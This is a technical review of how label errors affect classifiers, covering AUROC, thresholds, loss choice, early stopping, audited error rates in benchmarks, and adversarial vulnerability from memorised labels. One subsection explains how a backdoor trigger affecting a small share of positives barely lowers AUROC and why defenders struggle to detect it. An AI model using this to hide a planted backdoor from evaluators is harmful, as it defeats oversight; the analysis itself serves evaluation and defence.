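Label errors can lower a classifier's accuracy even when they preserve its ranking of inputs, and therefore its AUROC. Suppose annotators miss 40% of positives but never mislabel a negative. An input that is positive with probability η then receives a positive label with probability 0.6η. The ranking stays the same, because 0.6η rises whenever η does. But a classifier fitted to these labels, with the usual threshold of 0.5, flags only inputs for which η exceeds 0.83. To maximise accuracy on clean data, the operator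 would have to lower the threshold to 0.3, which requires knowing something about the errors. When annotators flip both classes at the same rate, 0.5 remains the right threshold. Menon and colleagues prove that for arbitrary mixtures of the two classes, the balanced error, which is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, is essentially the only threshold-based measure that can be optimised without knowing anything about the errors.

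They tested the theory by flipping training labels at random, training a small neural network on each of 100 corrupted versions of the data, and measuring performance on clean test labels. On Spambase, a collection of emails, flipping 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives lowered the AUROC from 0.975 to 0.951. The error rate rose from 6.5% to 10.8%, even though they had adjusted the threshold using their estimates of the noise. On MNIST, a much larger collection of handwritten digits, the AUROC fell only from 0.991 to 0.988.

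So the ranking did get worse, if only a little, and the reason is that the guarantee assumes unlimited data. Take two candidate rankings with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93. Clean labels show a gap of 0.02. With α = β = 40% the gap is 0.004, while the chance variation in a measured AUROC is about as large as before. That variation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap one fifth the size takes about 25 times as much data to detect. In general the data needed grow as

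1/(1 − α − β)²

which is 1.2 times the clean amount at 5% errors in each class and 2.8 times at 20%. At 45% it is 100 times. For the rare positives above, with their factor of 0.16, it is about 39 times.

Formal results show the same pattern. Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the AUROC lost by training on a finite noisy sample, proportional to 1/(1 − α − β) and to the inverse square root of the sample size. In *Learning from Label Proportions*, Scott and Zhang (2020) bound the balanced error and find that noise multiplies the effective sample size by (1 − α − β)². Both bounds are for the worst case, so a particular problem may need less data than they suggest.

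### The choice of loss

Practical training methods don't maximise AUROC directly, because the count of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps as scores change and so provides no useful gradient. Engineers replace the count with a smooth loss on z, the difference between the two scores in a pair. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that this replacement can remove AUROC's protection against corrupted labels.

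The derivation of the formula relied on pairs from the same class contributing one half regardless of the classifier. With a smooth loss ℓ, such a pair contributes ℓ(z) in one order and ℓ(−z) in the other. If the two always add up to the same constant, the classifier can't change the total, and the derivation still holds. Losses with this property, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᶻ), are called symmetric. For the common logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sum grows as the scores move apart. Training then also pushes the scores of examples from the same class together, which is unrelated to ranking positives above negatives.

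Their experiments used only 500 examples labelled positive and 500 labelled negative, with α = 35% and β = 45%. Spambase was again one of the data sets, and they repeated each test 20 times.

| Loss | Symmetric? | AUROC on clean test data |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinged, 1 − z | yes | 0.909 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 0.860 |
| Logistic | no | 0.792 |
| Squared | no | 0.736 |

With clean labels, the losses performed about equally well. But symmetry alone wasn't enough. The unhinged loss, which has no lower bound, did poorly when the experimenters moved to image-recognition networks.

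The result is compatible with the success of Menon and colleagues, whose network minimised a squared loss, because their noise was milder. Also, the probability of a positive label after corruption always rises with the true probability, so a flexible model with enough data recovers the ranking with an ordinary loss too. The choice of loss matters most when data are scarce and the labels are very noisy, which is also when the formula predicts trouble.

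None of this covers errors that depend on the individual example. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) studies one such case, where annotators label only some of the positives and the chance of a label varies by input. Its method corrects for this bias using an estimate of that chance for each input. With random errors of standard deviation up to 0.15 added to the estimates, the method often still worked well, though its performance tended to fall as the errors grew.

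### How good could the ranking be?

A low AUROC on clean test data can come from contamination, or from classes that overlap so much that no classifier could do better. Comparing the score with the best AUROC that any model could achieve on the task helps distinguish the two. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) estimates this maximum without training a model.

They start from soft labels, which state the probability η that an input is positive. If θ is the overall share of positives, and η and η′ belong to two inputs drawn at random, the ceiling is

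AUC* = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

The term η(1 − η′) is the probability that the first input is positive and the second negative, and η′(1 − η) is the probability of the reverse. The best possible ranking follows the more likely order, so the smaller term is the probability that it gets the pair wrong. Suppose half of all inputs are positive with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The smaller term is 0.09 for two inputs from the same half and 0.01 for inputs from different halves, which averages 0.05. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.90. A model that scores 0.89 on this task can gain at most 0.01 from cleaner training data.

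Soft labels usually come from several people's votes, which can be distorted. For instance, annotators who see a blurred copy of a picture will be less certain than the original warrants. The method tolerates distortion if it preserves the order of the probabilities and if each input also has one ordinary label drawn according to the true probabilities. It fits the rising curve that best links the distorted probabilities to the ordinary labels, then reads corrected probabilities off the curve. With this correction, the proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, which is slower than the square root rate for clean soft labels. In a simulation with 10,000 points, 20% of them positive, the corrected estimates came close to the true ceiling, while estimates from the uncorrected soft labels missed it by about ten times the width of the confidence interval.

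The highest achievable AUROC is unknown for real data sets, so Ushio and colleagues test estimates of it by deliberately adding label noise. If they replace a random share ν of the labels with random ones that are positive with probability θ, the highest achievable AUROC must change from AUC* to (1 − ν)AUC* + ν/2. This is the corrupted-AUROC formula with α + β = ν, and they penalise an estimator whose results fall outside the range the formula allows. Their method doesn't cover corruption that varies arbitrarily from one example to the next.

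### A boundary can move while AUROC stays the same

The two bell curves from the previous section show the opposite problem, a damaged classifier with an undamaged AUROC. Stray points at −10 again make up a share ε of the positive class. A natural score for the nearest-mean rule is the squared distance from the measurement x to the negative mean minus the squared distance to the positive mean. With means m₋ and m₊, this works out as

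score = 2(m₊ − m₋)x + (m₋² − m₊²)

The second part is the same for every input, so it can't affect the ranking. The first part ranks inputs by x as long as m₊ is greater than m₋. A random positive has a higher x than a random negative with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921 with clean training data. With 10% stray points, the AUROC is still 0.921, but the classifier wrongly flags 32.6% of negatives, up from 15.9%.

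At ε = 2/11, where the two means coincide, every input gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. Just above that share, the ranking is reversed and the AUROC is 0.079. Someone who tracked only AUROC as contamination increased would see no change before this sudden drop.

This abruptness comes from having a single feature, which a linear score can only rank forwards or backwards. With more features, the classifier's ranking direction can tilt by degrees. For example, suppose a second measurement follows N(0,1) in both classes, so it is useless for telling them apart. The bad examples have the typical positive value of +1 on the first measurement but a value of 10 on the second. The positive mean is then (1, 10ε) and the negative mean is (−1, 0), so the classifier gives some weight to the useless measurement. Its AUROC on clean data is Φ(√2/√(1 + 25ε²)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a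 standard normal variable is below t.

| Bad share of positive class | AUROC, stray points at −10 on the only feature | AUROC, stray points at 10 on a useless second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 1% | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 5% | 0.921 | 0.915 |
| 10% | 0.921 | 0.897 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.841 |

The early losses in the last column grow with the square of ε, as the general argument about smooth losses suggests. Real classifiers have many features and can suffer both a shifted boundary and a ranking that has lost information. An operator can correct the boundary by choosing a new threshold, but this won't restore the ranking.

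### Thresholds and the top of the ranking

A shifted boundary changes the false-positive and false-negative rates at the threshold in use, so experimenters should report both alongside AUROC. F1 at that threshold is also useful if the share of positives stays fixed.

Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents*, ran into this problem with a document classifier. They had only unlabelled documents and keywords for the topic they wanted, so they used the keywords to assign rough labels. Training on these labels could produce a good ranking, but the default threshold failed. They argue that the right threshold can't be determined from the data without further assumptions. Their remedy requires knowing the share of positives: if 30% of documents belong to the topic, the classifier flags the top 30%. This greatly improved F1 and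 accuracy. In the single-feature bell-curve example, flagging the top half of a large clean sample would return the boundary to 0 and accuracy to 84.1%, even with 10% stray points in the positive class.

Damage at the very top of the ranking is harder to notice from AUROC, and it matters most to operators who can tolerate few false alarms. For example, a spam filter might start out perfect on a test set of 100,000 emails, of which 100 are spam. Contaminated training data could then cause it to give its highest scores to a certain kind of newsletter that makes up 1% of the legitimate email. The newsletters would outrank all the spam, but if everything else stayed in order, each spam email would still outrank 99% of the legitimate ones, so the AUROC would fall only from 1 to 0.99.

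But the first 999 emails in the ranking are all legitimate. If the operator sets the threshold to allow false positives on 0.5% of legitimate email, the filter catches no spam. Average precision falls from 1 to about 0.05 because every spam email ranks below those 999 legitimate ones.

Recall at the operator's chosen false-positive rate shows the fault directly. Another option is partial AUROC, which Xie and colleagues describe as the area under only part of the curve, for example where the false-positive rate is below 1%. Here it would be zero. Both measures depend on the few highest-scoring negatives, so they need a large test set. With 1,000 negatives, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a single false positive.

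### Backdoors and other small groups

A backdoor attacker wants certain inputs to slip through. Suppose a share q of the positives in the test set carry the trigger, and the trigger sends them to the bottom of the ranking. Only pairs that include one of these positives can change. They make up a share q of all pairs, and each can at worst go from right to wrong, so

fall in AUROC ≤ q

When a trigger makes a classifier score a fraction q of the positives below every negative, the new AUROC is (1 − q) times the old one, provided those positives would otherwise score like the rest. With q = 1%, an AUROC of 0.95 drops only to 0.9405, even though every attack succeeds. With one triggered input in 10,000 positives, the drop is below 0.0001, far less than the usual variation between training runs.

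To see the damage, a tester has to add the trigger to positive test examples and calculate the false-negative rate on those examples alone. Researchers call this rate the attack success rate when the attacker wants positives to pass as negative. The test is easy for an experimenter who planted the backdoor but hard for a defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Average precision and partial AUROC on clean data won't reveal the damage either.

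The bound applies to any small group, whether or not someone caused the problem deliberately. Suppose a filter misjudges every email that contains a certain rare word. If those emails make up 0.1% of the spam and none of the legitimate mail, AUROC can fall by no more than 0.001. Testers can find such failures by calculating error rates for each group separately, but only if they have thought to define the group and have enough examples of it. They also need a separate test for kinds of input that were absent from training, because an AUROC for two known classes doesn't measure how well the model recognises unfamiliar inputs.

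## How much accidental label error can a classifier absorb?

If label errors are purely random, the answer in principle is nearly half of all labels. Suppose each label in a two-class problem flips with the same probability ρ. An input that is positive with probability η then receives a positive label with probability

½ + (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

If the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random with probability ρ, and ρ is below one half, the best decision for every input stays the same. This is because the probability of a positive label after flipping is above ½ exactly when the original probability, η, is. With ρ = 40% and η = 0.9, the probability drops to 0.58, which is still a majority. With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the true class remains the most common label until the share of wrong labels reaches (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. *Deep Learning is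 Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grow, without any correction for the errors.

In a finite training set, random label errors affect rare kinds of input first, because wrong labels can more easily outnumber correct ones by chance when there are few examples. Suppose a spam filter was trained on 11 emails of some unusual kind, all legitimate, and follows the majority of their labels. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If 40% are flipped, it is wrong 25% of the time, and it takes about 100 such emails to bring that down to 2%.

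### A case where more data does not help

The choice of model can also cause errors. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules, repeatedly adding the rule that most reduces a convex loss. In *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Long and Servedio restate a theorem they published in 2010. It covers any label-flip rate between 0 and ½ and a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic loss and the exponential loss used by AdaBoost. For each such rate and loss, there is a data set that a linear rule can classify perfectly, but on which the linear rule that minimises the loss on the flipped labels gets half of the clean examples wrong. The theorem concerns the exact minimum, so a larger sample would not fix the problem.

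Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, write out the example. It has four training examples, all positive, at three points:

(1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and, twice, (γ, −γ)

Here γ is a small positive number. The rule predicts "positive" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. It has no constant term, so it can't predict "positive" for every possible input. The weights (1, 0) classify all four examples correctly.

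With flipped labels, some copies of every point are negative, so very confident scores incur a large loss. The loss is therefore lowest with a moderate score at (1, 0), which determines w₁. The other points lie so close to the origin that only a large w₂ can raise their scores much. Increasing w₂ by one adds 5γ to the score of one point and subtracts γ from the score of each of the two examples in the pair. That is a net gain, so the loss is lowest at a w₂ large enough to misclassify the pair. For the logistic loss with γ = 0.01 and 10% flips, the weights are about (2.3, 18.8). Each example in the pair then has a score of −0.17, so the classifier misclassifies half of the data.

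The example has an unusual geometry, with one point about 70 times further from the origin than the pair. Its γ also has to suit the flip rate. At 1% flips, γ = 0.01 causes no errors, and only values below about 0.0085 do. The result also depends on the linear model. Mansour and colleagues prove that boosting decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules on the same data, with the same losses, finds the best decision at any flip rate below one half, because those models can treat the pair separately. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that boosting will fail on ordinary data, even though AdaBoost's poor accuracy in experiments with noisy labels prompted it.

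Changing the loss can protect a classifier from random label flips without making it accurate. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, did well in the AUROC experiments above, and for linear rules of limited size, random flips do not change which rule minimises it. But minimising it amounts to comparing class means, and Long and Servedio construct another separable data set where the resulting rule misclassifies half of the examples even without label noise.

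### The general pattern first, the exceptions later

Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid the problem linear classifiers have, but that flexibility also lets them memorise wrong labels. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could fit an entire training set whose labels were all random. Such a network can't beat chance on new examples (10% accuracy with ten equally common classes), so a network can get a perfect training score without learning anything useful. In the same year Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on partly wrong labels learn the simple, shared patterns first and fit the wrong labels later. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces many current methods back to this finding, which implies that examples with a consistently small loss are probably labelled correctly.

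The usual explanation is that correctly labelled examples of a class push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, while the effects of scattered wrong labels largely cancel. Once the network fits the correct labels, their influence fades and the wrong labels dominate the updates. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network goes through these two stages on a simple model of image data. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports small networks that fitted wrong labels before correct ones, on modular arithmetic and on handwritten digits, when every training step used the whole data set.

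In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that a current model follows the usual order, learning the correct classes before it memorises the wrong labels. They took ViT-S, a small vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 after changing 60% of the labels to random wrong classes. In a sample of 5,000 training images, 58.4% had a wrong label. After two passes through the data, the network disagreed with 61.0% of the labels, close to what a perfect classifier would do. After 40 passes, it disagreed with only 1.9%, and its accuracy on clean test images was 48.1%, compared with 98.4% for a network trained on clean labels.

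Early stopping, which means ending training before the memorising stage, would evidently have saved most of the accuracy here. However, the network may not have learnt the hard but correctly labelled examples by then. On a smaller set of 10,000 images, ViT-S's predictions still differed from 27% of the sampled labels after two passes, although only 5.2% of those labels were wrong. A validation set with randomly flipped labels can be used to choose when to stop, because the model's disagreement with its labels still rises with the true error rate. If the validation labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, this method will tend to stop training too late.

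Some networks don't seem to need early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures and 1,400 pictures of automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. As usual, small and shallow networks got worse on new cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles. Large, deep networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and then hardly declined. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

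They explain how this is possible using a kernel method, a simpler learner that predicts from similarities to the training examples. One part of its similarity measure picks up the shared rule, and another adjusts the prediction at individual training examples. If the second part is too weak, fitting the random labels distorts the shared rule, and stopping training early helps. At the right balance, the fully trained model has the lowest error of any kernel and stopping time they considered. It is not yet known how deep networks might reach such a balance.

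Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise that large, accurate image networks don't benefit from early stopping. Li and colleagues found evidence against this for pretrained networks, whose test accuracy peaked long before training ended. Even when memorising wrong labels is harmless in the sense that stopping earlier would not have improved accuracy, training on clean labels might have.

### When correct labels are plentiful

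The most striking figures for noise tolerance come from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of clean examples and added randomly labelled ones, without using any method to correct the errors.

| Data | Random labels per clean label | Share of all labels that are wrong | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 89% | 91% |
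| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (true class among five guesses) |

All three contamination rates are below the theoretical limit, which is 90% for the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the results agree with the formula above. These networks still had all the clean examples, so the results don't show that a data set can lose 89% of its correct labels without harm. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Each image also appeared many times with different labels, which might have let the networks average out the errors, but the MNIST results were nearly identical when new images replaced the repeats.

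The networks also tolerated errors that favoured particular wrong classes, provided the correct label was still the most common by at least a small margin. Images from outside CIFAR-10's ten classes lowered accuracy about half as much as mislabelled images from inside them.

### Error rates in real data sets

Wrong labels are common enough in practice for these questions to matter. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images relabeled by three paid online workers, and released several versions of the results as CIFAR-10N. Using one worker's answer per image makes about 17% of the labels wrong, and a majority vote lowers this to 9%. The widely used version with 40% wrong labels picks a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one, so it is a deliberately hard test and doesn't represent a typical annotator.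 With 100 classes instead of ten, single workers were wrong on 40% of images without any such selection.

Labels from the web can be just as bad. Wei and colleagues list estimated label error rates of 38% for Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing pictures, and about 20% for Food-101N, a collection of food pictures. Both estimates come from subsets that people checked.

Benchmark test sets are cleaner but still contain label errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten of them. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches,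 with 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm passed.

Later audits have generally found more label errors. Guo's figures for the same ImageNet images, given earlier, were 11.1% and 15.7%, about two to three times as high. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) finds that the new label differs from the original for 8.1% of 30,908 relabelled ImageNet records. The estimates vary partly because audits include different images and treat pictures of several objects differently.

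Algorithms that look for label errors can miss most of them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a review of a standard collection of scanned documents, in which seven annotators worked for about two years and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. The kind of algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues used put the error rate at 2% to 6% and caught at most 23% of the wrong labels. It relies on a model trained on those same labels, and when the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model learns the errors as if they were correct.

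### Different errors at the same rate

Consistent errors can also do more damage in training than random ones, even at a low overall rate. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a collection are blurry trucks, and annotators label 60% of these "automobile". If they get only 3.3% of the other pictures wrong, the overall error rate is 9%. But the majority label for a blurry truck is now "automobile", so a classifier that fits these labels as well as possible misclassifies every blurry truck and loses ten points of accuracy, however much data it has. With enough data, uniform flips at the same 9% rate would not reduce its accuracy.

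Class-dependent errors, where the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, fall between these two cases. They don't change the best decision as long as the correct label keeps its majority within every class. Once it loses that majority, accuracy can fall as fast as the error rate rises. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites losses of up to about 20% from class-dependent errors at a rate of 20%. We would expect that loss if, for example, annotators always swapped two of ten equally common classes.

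The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data at different shares of wrong training labels. A fall of at least one percentage point counts as a clear loss. The figures for ResNet-34, a convolutional network, come from Wei and colleagues. Those for ViT-S come from Li and colleagues, who trained it until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. CIFAR-10H is the smaller set of 10,000 images mentioned above. The last row, from *LiLAW* (2025), is for a pretrained network in which training changed only the final layer.

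| Model, data and kind of error | 0% | 5% | 9–10% | 17–20% | 40% | 60% | First clear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 92.9 | – | 92.1 | 91.0 | 86.7 | – | 17% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, human | 92.9 | – | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.7 | – | 9% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, uniform | 98.4 | – | – | 90.6 | – | 48.1 | 20% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, human | 98.4 | – | 94.6 | 91.0 | 72.1 | – | 9% |
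| ViT-S, CIFAR-10H, human | 98.1 | 96.6 | – | – | – | – | 5% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100, uniform | 90.8 | – | – | 84.8 | – | 54.1 | 20% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100, human | 90.8 | – | – | – | 68.9 | – | 40% |
| Final layer only, CIFAR-100, uniform | 80.9 | – | 79.6 | 78.7 | 76.8 | – | 10% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison of human and artificial errors. Wei and colleagues generated the artificial errors so that each class was mislabeled as each other class at the same rate as in the human labels. The only difference was which images were mislabeled. With 9% of labels wrong, the human errors lowered accuracy by 5.1 points and the artificial ones by 0.8. With 100 classes and 40% of labels wrong, though, the gap was only 1.2 points.

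The ViT-S results don't show such a gap. The model lost 7.4 points with human errors at 17% and 7.8 with uniform errors at 20%. On CIFAR-100, the result for human errors at 40% is about halfway between the uniform results at 20% and 60%. One possible reason is that ViT-S had memorised almost every wrong label of either kind. Wei and colleagues observed that ResNet-34 memorised human errors more readily than artificial ones, so much of the difference in their experiment may come from how soon a network memorises the errors, rather than from their effect once memorised.

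Results for text also conflict. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an early pretrained language model, withstood artificial label errors but was harmed by realistic ones. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) found the opposite on its own benchmark. When 40% or 60% of the labels were wrong, a model did much better with real errors than with uniformly random ones.

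Human errors can be milder than uniform errors because they are often nearly right. In the 100-class labels, 35% of the wrong labels are from the same group as the true class, such as another kind of tree, compared with about 4% if errors were uniform. Plain accuracy counts an oak labelled "maple" and an oak labelled "telephone" as equally wrong. A measure that gives credit for the right group would show less damage from human errors.

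The effects of label error look even milder, misleadingly so, if the test labels contain the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues examined mislabelled test images and found that larger networks' predictions matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks' did, and the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by six percentage points.

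### Where accuracy starts to fall

In all but one row of the table, the first clear loss occurs at the lowest rate tested, so accuracy probably starts to fall at lower rates than the last column suggests. The exception is ResNet-34 with class-dependent errors, and even there the 0.8 points lost at 9% are well outside the variation between runs. Accuracy fell at every rate of label error tested in these experiments. A label error rate of 5%, which is lower than most estimates for ImageNet, lowered ViT-S's accuracy by 1.5 points, nearly doubling its error rate from 1.9% to 3.4%.

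Still, accuracy usually fell by much less than the share of wrong labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training image, so it would lose about 20 points at 20% uniform errors. ViT-S lost only 7.8 points on CIFAR-10, even though it had memorised practically all the wrong labels, so most of them had little effect on how it classified other images. Memorised errors may matter more for deliberately altered inputs. At 60% errors, ViT-S had lost almost all of this resistance. It scored 48.1%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier would score about 40%.

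How much of the network is trained matters at least as much as the error rate. When only the final layer was trained, 40% uniform errors lowered accuracy by about four points, a smaller drop than 20% errors caused in the fully trained ViT-S on CIFAR-100. A single layer has too few parameters to memorise many individual labels. The figures in the last row include a weighting scheme that *LiLAW* proposes for noisy data, but without it the drop at 40% was only about one point greater. The model with only its final layer trained started from a lower clean accuracy, 80.9% against 90.8%, though the two experiments used different networks. A larger network can also help. *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) found that larger vision transformers kept more of their accuracy under uniform errors than smaller ones of the same design.

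Label errors damaged the classifier's ranking of examples less than its decisions. In the final-layer experiment, AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984 as the label error rate rose from 0 to 40%.

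## Does contamination make a classifier easier to fool or worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs?

A network can memorise a wrong label and still classify nearly every new input correctly, because the error can be confined to that training example and a small region around it. Ordinary test inputs rarely fall in that region, but an attacker who can alter inputs slightly may be able to push many of them into it.

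Suppose inputs lie evenly along a line 100 units long, and all of them truly belong to class A. The training set includes 50 examples mislabelled B, spaced two units apart, and the trained classifier predicts B only within 0.005 of each. A random test input falls in one of these intervals with probability 50 × 0.01/100, so the test error is 0.5%. If an attacker can shift each input by up to half a unit, any input within 0.505 of a mislabelled example can be moved into one of the intervals, so the adversarial risk is 50 × 1.01/100, or 50.5%.

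The gap can be much wider in higher dimensions. If the attacker can move an input by a distance equal to the pocket's radius, the vulnerable region has twice the pocket's radius, and in ten dimensions it has 1,024 times the pocket's volume.

### Adversarial error rises before test error

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on ordinary test data. In *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) tested whether such models are also hard to fool. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise, and flipped a share of the labels. They trained a small network on these examples and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

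With little pixel noise, the copies of each picture were too alike for the network to memorise individual labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With a medium amount, the network began to memorise labels, and adversarial error then climbed rapidly while test error remained very low. With the most pixel noise, both kinds of error rose, but adversarial error rose more.

In the network's internal representations, most of the altered 0s that it mistook for 1s lay close to training 0s mislabelled "1", which supports the explanation by pockets. These mistakes were much rarer early in training, when the network had learnt the clean examples but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, so stopping early also protects against this kind of attack.

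Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on the full MNIST collection and, with three network designs, on CIFAR-10. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, read some rough figures off the curves for one of the designs, DenseNet121. After training with random labels on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, it had an adversarial error of about 80% against changes of 0.004 per pixel, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. With random labels on 70% of images, changes of 0.001 were enough for the same error. (A random label is right one time in ten here, so the contamination rates are about 9% and 63%.)

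Networks trained on clean labels are also easy to fool, and Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that removing wrong labels would not make a network robust. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that memorisation doesn't seem to be responsible for this vulnerability at all. Like earlier work, it blames "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can disturb. The survey says relevant studies are lacking and relies on inference, although the experiments above had appeared three years earlier. Non-robust features may well explain why networks trained on clean labels are vulnerable, but they don't explain why adversarial error rises with the share of wrong labels.

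### A theorem about every interpolating classifier

Paleka and Sanyal prove that, with enough training data, random label errors make any interpolating classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues assumed that the data fall into dense clusters, each with a single class, but the newer one does not.

It relies on the covering number. A ball is the set of all inputs within some radius of a centre, and the covering number of a set of inputs is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together cover it. Let s be the largest change the attacker can make, and let C be a bounded set of inputs that a random input belongs to with probability μ(C). Write N for the covering number of C with balls of radius s/2. There are two classes and n training examples, and each label flips independently with probability ε. If

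n ≥ (8N / (εμ(C))) log(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels satisfies

adversarial risk ≥ μ(C)/4

The proof starts from the fact that two points in the same ball of radius s/2 are at most s apart. One mislabelled training example therefore makes every input of its true class in the same ball vulnerable, because the attacker can move any of those inputs onto it.

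1. Keep only the class that is more common in C, which accounts for at least half of μ(C), and cover it with at most N balls.
2. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of that class. Together the discarded balls hold less than half of it, so the remaining ones hold at least a quarter of μ(C).
3. A random training example of that class falls into a given remaining ball and has the wrong label with probability at least ε/(2N). Among k such examples, the chance that none does so is at most (1 − ε/(2N))ᵏ.
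4. This chance shrinks exponentially as k grows. With the sample size above, it is so small that even after adding it up over all the balls, every one of them very probably contains a mislabelled example.

For N = 1,000, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, with C containing all inputs, the theorem requires about two million examples to guarantee an adversarial risk of 25%. At ε = 1%, it requires about ten million. A lower error rate increases the number of examples required but doesn't prevent the result, because the condition depends on εn, the expected number of wrong labels.

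### Why real networks are worse than the theorem predicts

An MNIST picture has 784 pixels. If C is the set of all possible pictures and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples. Their estimate is rough, because the balls are cubes with sides of 0.2, and 5⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, would fill C. Both numbers are far larger than any dataset could be, but the experiments showed the effect with 50,000 images.

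Real pictures occupy only a small part of that space, so a better choice of C could lower the number a lot. Paleka and Sanyal check whether this could be the whole explanation. If the data varied in only k dimensions, the covering number would grow like s⁻ᵏ, and with a fixed sample size the theorem would take effect at a constant value of εsᵏ. For DenseNet121, a sevenfold cut in noise went with a fourfold increase in s at the same adversarial error. Keeping εsᵏ constant would then require 4ᵏ = 7, or k of about 1.4, which is too low because photographs of animals and vehicles plainly vary in more than two ways.

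A sharper proof can't close the gap without further assumptions either. Paleka and Sanyal construct a counterexample with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where random points are almost always far apart. A classifier that is right everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points fits all 1.01ᵈ training examples, yet its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows. Ordinary training doesn't find such a classifier, however.

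They infer that the cause is inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit the training data over others. In their illustration, all the data lie on a line in a plane. Each memorised error creates a T-shaped region that the classifier gets wrong. The T's narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point, and its wide head sits above the line. Test inputs stay on the line, so they almost never fall in the stem. But an attacker can push any input beneath the head up into it, so a few wrong labels can expose a large share of inputs.

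A linear classifier with many features can behave similarly. Suppose the main feature is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and every training example also has a quirk of size 0.1 in a feature that no other example uses. A classifier that relies on the main feature alone is always right, and an attacker has to move an input by 1 to change the answer. If one positive example is mislabelled as negative, the classifier can fit it by putting a weight of −20 on its quirk, which takes that example's score from +1 to −1. New inputs lack this quirk, so test accuracy is still 100%. But an attacker who adds slightly more than 0.05 of it to any positive input makes the score negative. With 100 memorised errors, an attacker can combine their quirks and needs a total change of only about 0.005.

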